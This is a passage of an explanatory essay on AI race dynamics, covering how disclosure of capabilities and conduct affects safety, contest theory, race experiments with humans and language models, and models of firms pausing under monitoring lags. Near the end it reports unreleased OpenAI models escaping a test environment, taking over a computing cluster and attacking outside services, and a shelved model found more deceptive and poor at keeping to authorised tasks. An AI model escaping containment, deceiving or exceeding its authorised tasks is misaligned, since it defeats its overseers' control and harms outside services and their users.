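Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to think about *m* for advanced AI. If developers can build it by training known kinds of system with more and more computing power, a lead in resources will probably decide the race, and *m* is high. If they still need to find new algorithms, and nobody knows which will work, a laggard may get lucky, and *m* is low. Progress in AI has come from both computing power and new algorithms, so it is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Decisiveness may also change during a race.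 Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as research advanced.

Competitors' beliefs about *m* affect their choices as much as its true value does. The journal article warns that hype about rapid, certain progress could make states cut corners for an advantage that does not exist. It also suggests studying races in which states disagree about decisiveness. A state that thinks luck will decide the outcome may still reduce its precautions if it expects its rival to think otherwise. Disclosing how uncertain a research path is could therefore reduce risk, even where disclosing who is ahead would not.

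Luck plays a similar role in a newer model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence, and also uses a logistic formula for the chance of winning. Its measure of technological uncertainty, σ, works as the inverse of decisiveness. The speed advantage from racing while the other country pauses is (1 − *s*)/σ, where *s* is the safety level of a country that races, so doubling the uncertainty halves the advantage.

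Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they would lose from a disaster. Risk rises in all three information cases when states would lose less. They suggest, by analogy with research on military casualties, that democracies may mind disasters more than autocracies do. A careful state lowers its own safety level when it faces a less careful rival, because losing to a reckless winner is worse than losing to a cautious one.

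In their plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively concluded that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. The corrected figures do not support that conclusion, but they also do not show that secrecy is generally best, because states in the model choose only once and cannot use what they learn to reach an agreement. The researchers warn readers in the summary not to rely too heavily on any one model, "including our own".

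### Three historical cases

The journal article tests the theory on four historical cases, one for each combination of information and gap. Each entry gives the risk that the lagging state supposedly took:

| Information | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | South African bomb programme: low | Missile race of the 1950s: high |
| Public | Space race: high | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

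Four cases that fill four boxes are not a strong test of a theory, particularly when the researchers choose the cases and judge how large each gap was. This leaves them a lot of room for interpretation. Emery-Xu and colleagues explained Soviet behaviour in the missile race differently in the August 2023 manuscript and in the journal article, but kept the case in the same box.

Sputnik is the example that fits best. Before October 1957 the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and the American satellite project, Vanguard, was delayed. The launch showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its own work. An American launch failed in December, and another put a satellite into orbit in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

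This shows that public news of a close rival can make a state speed up. It does not show that the state took less care, since a government can also go faster by spending more. The United States later did so, giving NASA, its space agency, more than 4% of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966. The model doesn't allow for extra spending, because it fixes each state's capability in advance. A failed satellite launch also harms mainly the country that attempts it, whereas a disaster in the model harms both sides equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. The one accident they mention, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, happened in 1986.

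South Africa's nuclear programme is harder to fit into this pattern. From 1971 the government followed what the political scientist Vipin Narang calls a "hidden" strategy, putting secrecy ahead of speed. It had six bombs by 1990 (simpler fission weapons, not thermonuclear ones as the article says) and dismantled the programme in 1990 and 1991. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race because rivals did not know how far behind they were.

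But South Africa knew it was far behind the United States and the Soviet Union, which had been building nuclear weapons for decades. If its rivals were instead the neighbouring states, South Africa was the leader, probably by a large gap. Either way, the case should not be classified as a small gap. The article also gives no evidence about how carefully South Africa built its bombs, which is what a safety level is supposed to measure.

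South Africa's reasons for secrecy also differed from those in the model. It feared isolation or retaliation if others discovered the programme, since neither superpower wanted it to have the bomb. The case shows that hiding a programme can avoid a hostile reaction, which could matter in a technology race. But this mechanism differs from the one in the model, where two close competitors stay careful because neither knows that the other is close.

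The Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, most states can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers, so they accept the treaty's limits and develop peaceful nuclear technology safely. The researchers cite Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build a bomb but have not risked a race.

The treaty also changed what states stood to gain from staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) describe its central bargain as nuclear powers sharing civilian nuclear technology in exchange for other states' promise not to pursue weapons. The journal article also mentions this exchange, along with the threat of strong international retaliation. Either could explain why states held back, even if nobody had known exactly how large the gap was. Argentina and Brazil are also awkward examples because a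 country that could build a bomb is not hopelessly behind.

The model includes no such bargain and no way for states to leave the race. A state that knows it is far behind still competes, and in the charted example it takes less care than it would if it were level. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a model in which a state can decide not to enter, noting that most states have never had a nuclear weapons programme. The treaty is evidence that laggards will stay out of a race if they are offered something in return, but weaker evidence that knowing they are behind makes them careful.

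## How contestants behave when they do or do not know their position

The historical cases give little evidence about whether a state that knows it is behind becomes more careful. Economists have studied a related question in contests, which are competitions, such as patent races and election campaigns, where everyone puts in effort but only the winner gets the prize. This research is about how hard contestants try, not how safe they are, so its results must be adapted before they apply to a dangerous technology.

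### The discouragement effect

Suppose two firms compete for a prize and the one that makes more effort wins. A firm's strength is the most effort it would be willing to make for the prize, which may be high because its costs are low or because it has a lot to gain. *Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2010) gives formulas for how much effort such firms make. If both firms know that each has a strength of 100, each makes 50 units of effort on average. If they know that one has a strength of only 50, that firm makes 12.5 units on average and the stronger firm makes 25, so total effort falls from 100 to 37.5.

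The weaker firm gives up completely half the time, because it would probably lose and would still have to pay for its effort. The stronger firm can therefore try less hard, and it never needs more than 50 units to win. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Both sides try less hard when they know there is a gap between them than when they know they are level.

Secrecy changes this. The table below shows each firm's average effort, with the stronger firm first, assuming that each firm's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

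| Strengths | Each firm knows only its own | Both firms know both |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 100 and 50 | 50 and 12.5 | 25 and 12.5 |
| 50 and 50 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 25 and 25 |
| Average over all pairs | 25 and 8.3 | 16.7 and 11.1 |

Revealing both strengths lowers total effort by a sixth, from 33.3 to 27.8. Kovenock and colleagues prove that revealing them lowers total effort whenever the two strengths are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. In this example, the whole fall comes from the stronger firm. Under secrecy it works hard in case its rival is strong too, but it works less hard when it can see that the rival is weak. The weaker firm works slightly harder on average, because it sometimes learns that its rival is not far ahead.

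### Whether firms want to reveal their strength

Kovenock and colleagues show that a firm always does worse by revealing its strength on its own initiative, whatever its rival does. This holds even for a strong firm that might hope to frighten its rival away. Their model assumes that the firm reveals hard evidence, unlike in a strategic announcement of a breakthrough.

In the example above, a firm with a strength of 100 expects a profit of 50 if neither firm reveals its strength, but 37 if it alone does so. Rivals with a strength below 37 give up, but the others now know exactly what they have to beat, and the strongest possible rival raises its effort from 50 to 63.

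Firms that would never disclose their strengths alone might accept an agreement or rule that applied to everyone. On average, two rival firms earn the same profits whether both reveal their strengths or neither does, so neither has a reason to object, and many risk-averse firms would prefer to share. Because sharing reduces effort, Kovenock and colleagues suggest banning such agreements where effort has wider benefits, as it often does in research. If the extra effort firms make without sharing is dangerous, the same result is an argument for allowing the agreements.

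The effect reverses when firms hold information about how much the prize is worth to both of them, such as how large a market will be. Sharing this information raises total effort and reduces expected profits to zero, so the firms will not agree to share it. An AI developer's test results may show both how strong the developer is and how much the technology can do, so publishing them could calm a race through the first kind of information and intensify it through the second.

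*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) compares contests in which a leader's effort makes the laggard's effort less effective, as may happen with strong patents, with contests in which it makes the laggard's effort more effective, because discoveries leak out through imitation and staff moves. An organiser who wants as much effort as possible should withhold information about contestants' costs in the first case and disclose it in the second. Standard contest models assume the first case, so their results may be a poor guide to an industry whose firms quickly copy each other.

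In *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025) find that disclosure always reduces total investment in contests between individuals, but not always in contests between groups. In group contests, telling members about others in their own group raises investment, while telling everyone about everyone can raise or lower it. A race between two countries, each with several laboratories, may be closer to a group contest.

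### Revealing progress during a contest

Contestants may also learn about each other while a contest is under way. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models two contestants who must complete two stages to win and do not know whether the first stage is possible. When one completes it, the other learns that the stage is possible, which is encouraging, but also that its rival is ahead, which is discouraging. The laggard carries on if the final prize is large enough compared with the cost of effort. Discouragement may therefore be weak in a race for something as valuable as advanced AI.

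Contestants also learn from a rival's lack of progress. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that the first stage is possible, and that if it is, each had an even chance of completing it by now. A contestant that knows only about its own failure lowers its estimate to 33%. One that also sees its rival's failure lowers its estimate to 20%, and is more likely to quit.

Bimpikis and colleagues find that, for the same expected prize spending, a live leaderboard makes it less likely that anyone will finish than secrecy does. If someone does finish, they finish sooner on average with the leaderboard, because a contestant who sees that the first stage is possible keeps working on it. An organiser can do better than the leaderboard by staying silent for a set period and then publishing any progress. This also does better than complete secrecy when the second stage takes much longer than the first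 and contestants begin with serious doubts that the first is possible.

The contest organiser wants the innovation. Someone afraid of the innovation would draw different lessons from the same model, because competitors could quit if they learned that everyone was stuck and keep going if they learned that one of them had succeeded.

This result depends on contestants making partial progress. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) studies contests in which success takes a single breakthrough. If the winner takes the whole prize, no disclosure policy produces more innovation than announcing every success immediately. Changing both the disclosure policy and the way the prize is divided can produce more.

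Theorists also differ on whether contestants work hardest when a race is close. Bimpikis and colleagues cite a 1987 model by Harris and Vickers in which the leader works harder as the gap narrows. They also cite a 2004 model by Hörner in which firms invest most when they are far ahead, to secure their lead, or when they are far enough behind to fear they won't be able to catch up.

### When effort means skipping precautions

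The discouragement effect depends on losers being unable to recover the effort they put in. But in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, a competitor that cuts safety is worse off for it only if it wins, so one that expects to lose has little reason to be careful.

Only the leader's half of the discouragement effect applies in these models. A leader that sees a wide gap can move more slowly and take more care. A laggard might be both discouraged and reckless, spending less on the race while skipping its safety tests.

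### People in a race with a safety choice

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 tokens, worth £2.

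Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the number of times the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

These rules strongly reward a small lead. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play safe earn 59 tokens each. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 tokens, even when the maximum risk is 90%. If both always play unsafe at that maximum risk, each can expect only about 7 tokens.

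Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but after the first round both groups played unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but found no such link.

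The 10% group was added after the first results were known. It played unsafe more often, 64% of the time. (A caption in the paper reverses this result.) The lower risk may not be the only reason for the difference, because this group also played later and came from a different mix of countries.

The better-known findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among players whose own last move was safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People seem to respond to a rival's recklessness, but how strongly is uncertain.

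The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Four of the main regressions include race position, and only one shows a significant link between being behind and playing unsafe, which applies to rounds after both players had played safe. In the estimates for rounds after a player's own unsafe move, players who were ahead were instead more likely to play unsafe again. Position also depends on earlier choices, because players get ahead by playing unsafe, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these links as causal.

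Both players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk in every round, so the experiment does not test secrecy against openness. A setback also harmed only the winner, who lost its earnings, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into this game, again with everything visible. The rates of unsafe play over the first five rounds varied widely:

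| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A rival's last move best predicted what Claude Sonnet 5 would do, as it did for humans, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85% of the time in these races, whatever its position.

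Instructions had a much larger effect. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5-nano, it also reversed the pattern, so that leaders played unsafe more often than those in last place.

It is unclear how well the models understood the race, because Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human players in testing how knowledge of a rival affects safety. The results matter more directly if developers let AI agents make decisions about safety, because the choice of model and a line in its instructions could determine how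 an agent responds to a rival.

### Changing what players can see

Other experiments do vary what contestants know, but they measure effort. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, had 180 students bid for a prize in two stages. The higher total bid won, and both players paid what they had bid. Between the stages, players learned either their rival's exact bid, only whether it was higher or lower than their own, or only whether it had reached a set level (a quarter of the prize in one version, half in another).

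The type of feedback made no detectable difference to total bids, as the theory behind the experiment predicted. Players together bid 7% to 9% more than the prize was worth with every type of feedback. Each figure had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

The discouragement effect was weaker than predicted. When players saw exact bids, a gap of half the prize should have made a trailing player 50 percentage points more likely to stop bidding, but the estimated increase was about 30 points. Players with a lead of that size should have cut their second bid by about 38% of the prize, but the estimated cut was about 4%, an imprecise figure. If leaders in a technology race behaved the same way, revealing a wide gap would improve safety less than the models predict, because most of the benefit comes from the leader slowing down.

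Goel and colleagues withheld feedback from players only in practice rounds, so they compared different amounts of information rather than openness with secrecy. They also cite two experiments on public leaderboards with contrasting results.

No experiment appears to have hidden positions from some players in a race where players also choose whether to act safely. Researchers could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's game to do this by removing the rival's moves, progress and risk from some players' screens. In a fuller test, both players would also lose their earnings if either had a setback, so that each had a reason to want the other to be careful.

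## Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players could see how far a rival had got and whether it had just played safe. The race models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues cover only information about a rival's progress, or strength. Knowing a rival's conduct (whether it is racing, slowing down or stopping) can have a different effect, because a firm can then make its own restraint depend on the rival's.

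In the earlier example, laboratories A and B know that they are level, and both are hasty if they choose only once. Suppose instead that the race has many stages, and that B is careful until it sees A being hasty, then hasty for good. If A is hasty, its chance of a safe win is 63% if B never responds and 35% if B responds at once. If A's haste goes unanswered for a share *x* of the race, its chance is roughly 63*x* + 35(1 − *x*) per cent. This is higher than the 50% it gets when both are careful only if *x* is above 54%, so A stays careful as long as B can notice and respond before about half the race is over, even though neither has learned anything new about the other's strength.

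Some AI developers say they want to slow down if their rivals do. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). In two 2026 papers, Fudenberg and Koh study how quickly firms need to learn what their rivals are doing.

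### Stopping in full view

*Racing to Ruin* describes two firms whose technology advances at a fixed speed until they stop. It treats stopping as irreversible because rebuilding teams and infrastructure could cost too much. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development also creates a hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives, which depends only on the more advanced firm. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

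When two firms are level, either could raise its profits by some proportion by advancing a little further while the other stood still. The ceiling is the first point at which the hazard is at least as large as that proportional rise. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past the ceiling.

The proof works backwards from the point where one firm has stopped at the ceiling. Its rival could then take the lead, but the extra profit would not justify the danger, so the rival stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it can stop without falling behind. The same argument works for any number of firms, since each one that stops leaves a smaller group with the same choice.

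Even with perfect observation, the ceiling can be dangerously high. In one of their examples, the hazard rises as technology advances, and two firms split a growing market according to the same logistic formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues used for the chance of winning. If a lead has no effect on market share, both firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0, by which point the chance of disaster is 22%. If a lead has a moderate effect, they can continue to about 3.5, by which point the chance is 78%.

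### When news of a stop is slow

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and until then cannot tell whether the rival is still racing. Stopping first now hurts a firm, because its rival keeps advancing and taking profits, and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm is willing to stop first, so both race forever and disaster is certain. There may also be other equilibria in which both firms stop.

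They calculate the limit for a simple case. Profits rise at rate α with a firm's own technology and fall at rate β with its rival's, the hazard is a constant λ that is greater than α, and firms discount future profits at rate *r*. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(*r*α).

With their values (α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and *r* = 0.1), the limit is 15 units of time, which is surprisingly long given that a disaster takes only 1 unit on average to arrive. At the limit, a firm is just willing to stop first even though its rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before a disaster. It accepts these odds because racing forever is worth only about as much as 1.2 units of time at its current profit, while a joint stop is worth 10 units. Under the formula, firms tolerate longer delays when the technology is more dangerous, and shorter ones when they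 are more impatient or gain more from progress.

Even with faster news, the firms may not stop exactly at the ceiling. Each would prefer to stop second and keep a small lead, a situation economists call a war of attrition. The reward for holding out is whatever a firm can gain before it learns that its rival has stopped, so faster news makes the reward smaller. Racing on together harms both firms at a steady rate, so holding out for long is not worthwhile when the reward is very small.

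Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to show that, when news is fast enough, the average overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the average delay, though this allows a large multiple. With the values above, their general bound applies only to average delays below about 0.05 and allows an overshoot of roughly 15 times the delay or more, but the true overshoot may be much smaller.

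### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop if it saw a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival will continue whatever happens. Faster detection does not always help with this uncertainty about intentions.

Firms in this position can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection makes it safer to go first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also makes an agreed stop harder to sustain. A firm can secretly carry on past the agreed time until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and it loses less by doing this when the proof arrives sooner.

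With the same values as before, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop:

| Average delay | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 2.3 | Firms may stop together or race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | Firms always race forever |
| Below 0.56 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

Cutting the delay from 3 to 1 would therefore remove the firms' only chance of stopping, but cutting it further, to 0.5, would give them a new one.

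In this example, faster detection does harm only when firms put the chance between about 7% and 12%. Below about 5%, they race forever however fast detection is. These percentages are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of success is attractive. With more trust, endless racing is much less likely. If each firm puts the chance at 50% and the average delay is 2, the probability that two firms willing to stop will race forever is at most about 4%.

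### Capabilities that stay hidden until deployment

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can never restart. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety work. If both firms pace, advancing at speed *g*, they face no danger, but each could earn more by pulling ahead.

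Suppose that capabilities stay hidden for a fixed monitoring lag, *L*. A firm deploys each new model *L* units of time after building it, and the model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only at deployment. To sustain pacing, each firm paces as long as it sees its rival pacing, and races forever once it sees anything else.

A longer lag makes cheating more attractive because the cheater moves at speed 1 while its rival continues at speed *g*. By the time the rival finds out, the cheater has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can start racing, but it can't go faster than the cheater, so the lead is permanent. The punishment comes too late to undo what the cheater has gained. (In *Racing to Ruin*, delay does its damage differently, by postponing the reward for stopping.)

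Proposition 4 of the paper states when pacing can survive. With a constant hazard, λ, whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

| Hazard | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | No, however short the lag |
| Between that and (1 − *g*)α | Only if the lag is no longer than a limit, *L*\* |
| At or above (1 − *g*)α | Yes, however long the lag |

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth a firm gets when both firms race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this, firms prefer a race to pacing, so the threat of a race does not deter cheating. The upper boundary is the extra growth a firm gets from racing while its rival paces forever. If the hazard is above this, a firm does not gain by cheating even if its rival never finds out.

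When the hazard grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value. The middle result then also requires the highest possible hazard to be below the upper boundary, so a few cases fall outside all three results.

Under the proposition, racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, including in the most dangerous case. A firm that slows down alone does not reduce the danger, because its rival is still racing. Short lags therefore make pacing possible but don't guarantee it.

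### How long a lag firms can tolerate

For a worked example, let α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. The boundaries are then at hazards of 0.5 and 1. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4.

Cheating is worth

(1 − *E*)/(1.5 + λ) + *E*/(2 + λ), where *E* = e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*).

The first term is what the cheater earns before its rival responds, and the second is what it earns afterwards. Setting the total equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

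*L*\* = −ln(0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ))/(1.5 + λ).

| Hazard | Value of cheating if the rival sees it at once | Longest tolerable lag | Cheater's lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

At a hazard of 0.8, cheating is worth 0.357 if the rival responds immediately, 0.4 if it responds after a lag of 0.35, and 0.415 after a lag of 0.6. Cheating is worth at most 0.435, even if the rival never responds.

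The units of time are arbitrary, so these lags cannot be converted to months. If capability, safety work, danger and discounting all moved twice as fast, the tolerable lags would halve. Faster safety work alone would lengthen them. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and firms facing a hazard of 0.6 could pace with any lag, rather than only with a lag below 0.09.

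The threat to race is believable in the middle case. A firm that discovers cheating does better by racing than by continuing to pace, because the profit it would lose by giving up each unit of capability outweighs the reduction in danger. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

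Their assumption that a hidden model has no effect until deployment is a strong one for AI. A developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which would make a hidden lead more valuable than they assume. An unreleased model may also be dangerous. That would probably deter some cheating, because the cheater would face the danger before earning anything from its lead, but it would also expose the rival to a danger it could not see.

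### More firms, unknown dangers and false alarms

Both papers give their main results for two firms. The ceiling extends to larger groups, but Fudenberg and Koh do not extend their results on delays. More firms would probably make restraint harder, because the danger remains if even one firm keeps racing. If each rival has an independent 80% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all are willing falls from 80% with one rival to 41% with four.

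Having more rivals also weakens each firm's reasons to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan) assumes that each laboratory weighs only the share of the danger that its own research adds. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four, even though the total danger at any given common speed is the same. Each laboratory chooses one speed and keeps to it, so these figures show how the temptation to race grows with the number of laboratories, but not whether observing rivals could control it.

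Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. In their worked example, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.8 can tolerate a lag of 0.35, but a firm that puts it at 0.4 will race even if its rival sees everything immediately, so one sceptical firm is enough to prevent pacing. Both firms must also know how far safety work has progressed, or they can't tell what speed counts as pacing. AI developers disagree about both the hazard and the progress of safety work.

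The ceiling also depends on whether stopping removes the danger. In an appendix to *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider technology that stays dangerous after development ends. A firm then weighs only the added danger from further progress. If the hazard is constant, progress adds no danger, so there is no ceiling.

A disaster in these models also destroys both firms' profits. If each accident instead cost the firms half their profits, a hazard of 0.8 would affect their decisions like a hazard of 0.4, and pacing would fail at any lag. The firms ignore harm to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took it into account.

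The omission of false alarms is more serious. Both models assume that a firm can rely on news about its rival. Suppose that, in the worked example with a hazard of 0.8, false alarms occur once every two units of time on average, and the first one makes both firms race forever. The longest tolerable lag falls only from 0.35 to 0.29, because pacing is still worthwhile while it lasts. But a false alarm is certain to happen eventually, and a disaster is then certain to follow, so pacing only delays it.

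Other models of AI agreements also leave out false alarms. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyses repeated cooperation in which alarms reveal defectors, and states that its result does not cover false alarms. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that inspectors' findings are true and accepts that false findings could make agreements harder.

Firms could avoid some mistakes by waiting for more evidence. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014) show in *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* that players can sustain cooperation by waiting to respond until the relevant signals have probably arrived. Their method works even if the signals contain small errors or, in one version, sometimes never arrive. But in a race, waiting helps a cheater. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that spends 0.2 units of time checking an alarm gives a cheater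 the same advantage as a lag that is 0.2 units longer.

### Why the 2013 finding still stands

Fudenberg and Koh's results are consistent with the 2013 finding because competitors use the information differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so a team that learns it is level with a rival can't reward the rival for being careful or respond if it isn't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms already know that they start level, and each uses new observations of capability to check whether the other has kept to the agreed speed.

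*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also leaves out the effect that makes public knowledge dangerous in the 2013 model. In its profit formula, an extra unit of capability raises a firm's profits by the same proportion whether its rival is close behind or far away, so news that a rival is close cannot directly increase the gain from another step forward. The market-sharing example in *Racing to Ruin* includes some of this effect. Rivalry raises the ceiling in that example, but firms still do not go past it if they can see each other stop.

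Knowing a rival's strength is also a poor substitute for knowing what it is doing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, although the gap in capability has not changed. A country that watched only the gap would not notice that it had less than half as much time to respond to cheating. In Gan's main example, this shrinking response time makes the agreement unsustainable after about 19 months, because by then the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

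Rivals learn how strong a developer is from a single set of test results, which may encourage a close rival to hurry. If the developer publishes results regularly and promptly, rivals also learn whether it is keeping to an agreed pace. Publishing results once, or long after the work, therefore carries much of the risk that Armstrong and colleagues identified but does little to support restraint. Evidence that a developer has stopped training larger models could support restraint without revealing how capable its existing models are.

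## Unreleased AI models as a source of uncertainty

Fudenberg and Koh measure the monitoring lag from when a firm builds a model to when it deploys it. AI developers have such a lag because they use new models internally before selling access to them, and they never sell access to some models. Rivals can study a released model for as long as they like, but they learn about an unreleased one only through rumour and what the developer, its staff or an outside evaluator discloses.

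### What outsiders can see

A laboratory's rivals can pay to test its released models, read its papers and benchmark scores, watch whom it hires, and estimate its computing capacity from the data centres it builds or rents. They learn a little more from the filings that financial rules require. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

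None of this directly shows how good a laboratory's internal models are or how fast its internal research is moving. Computing capacity limits how much research a laboratory can do, but outsiders can't see how it divides its chips between training, experiments and customers. Hiring is a weaker sign than it was, because AI now does some of the work new staff would have done. Even public models are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the nonprofit evaluator METR.

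Accidents can also reveal what a laboratory has built. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The incident gave rivals some idea of how well those models could hack. IFP, an American think tank, cites it as evidence that developers struggle to control new models.

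### How long models stay inside

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), the British AI safety organisation Apollo Research warned that one company could get far ahead without outsiders noticing, because it expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, including to automate their own research.

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers now keep models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. The faster a laboratory's research moves, the larger the hidden lead such a delay creates. A laboratory working at twice its old speed makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve.

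Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes "Model 2", another model that outsiders can't test. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that the company may be holding it back because it is specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers. A rival would draw a different conclusion from each of these reasons. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July, so its information was already a month old when it was published.

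The public knows why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but little else about the model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 and shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

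OpenAI had already built the model, but a rival that tracked only releases would have seen a gap in October and might have concluded that OpenAI was struggling to make progress. The announcement corrected that mistake, though rivals still could not inspect the model, measure its capabilities or check whether OpenAI went on using it internally. Cancelling a release is good evidence that a company is careful about what reaches customers, but weaker evidence that it has slowed its research. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

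### An outside look at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about research inside a leading laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

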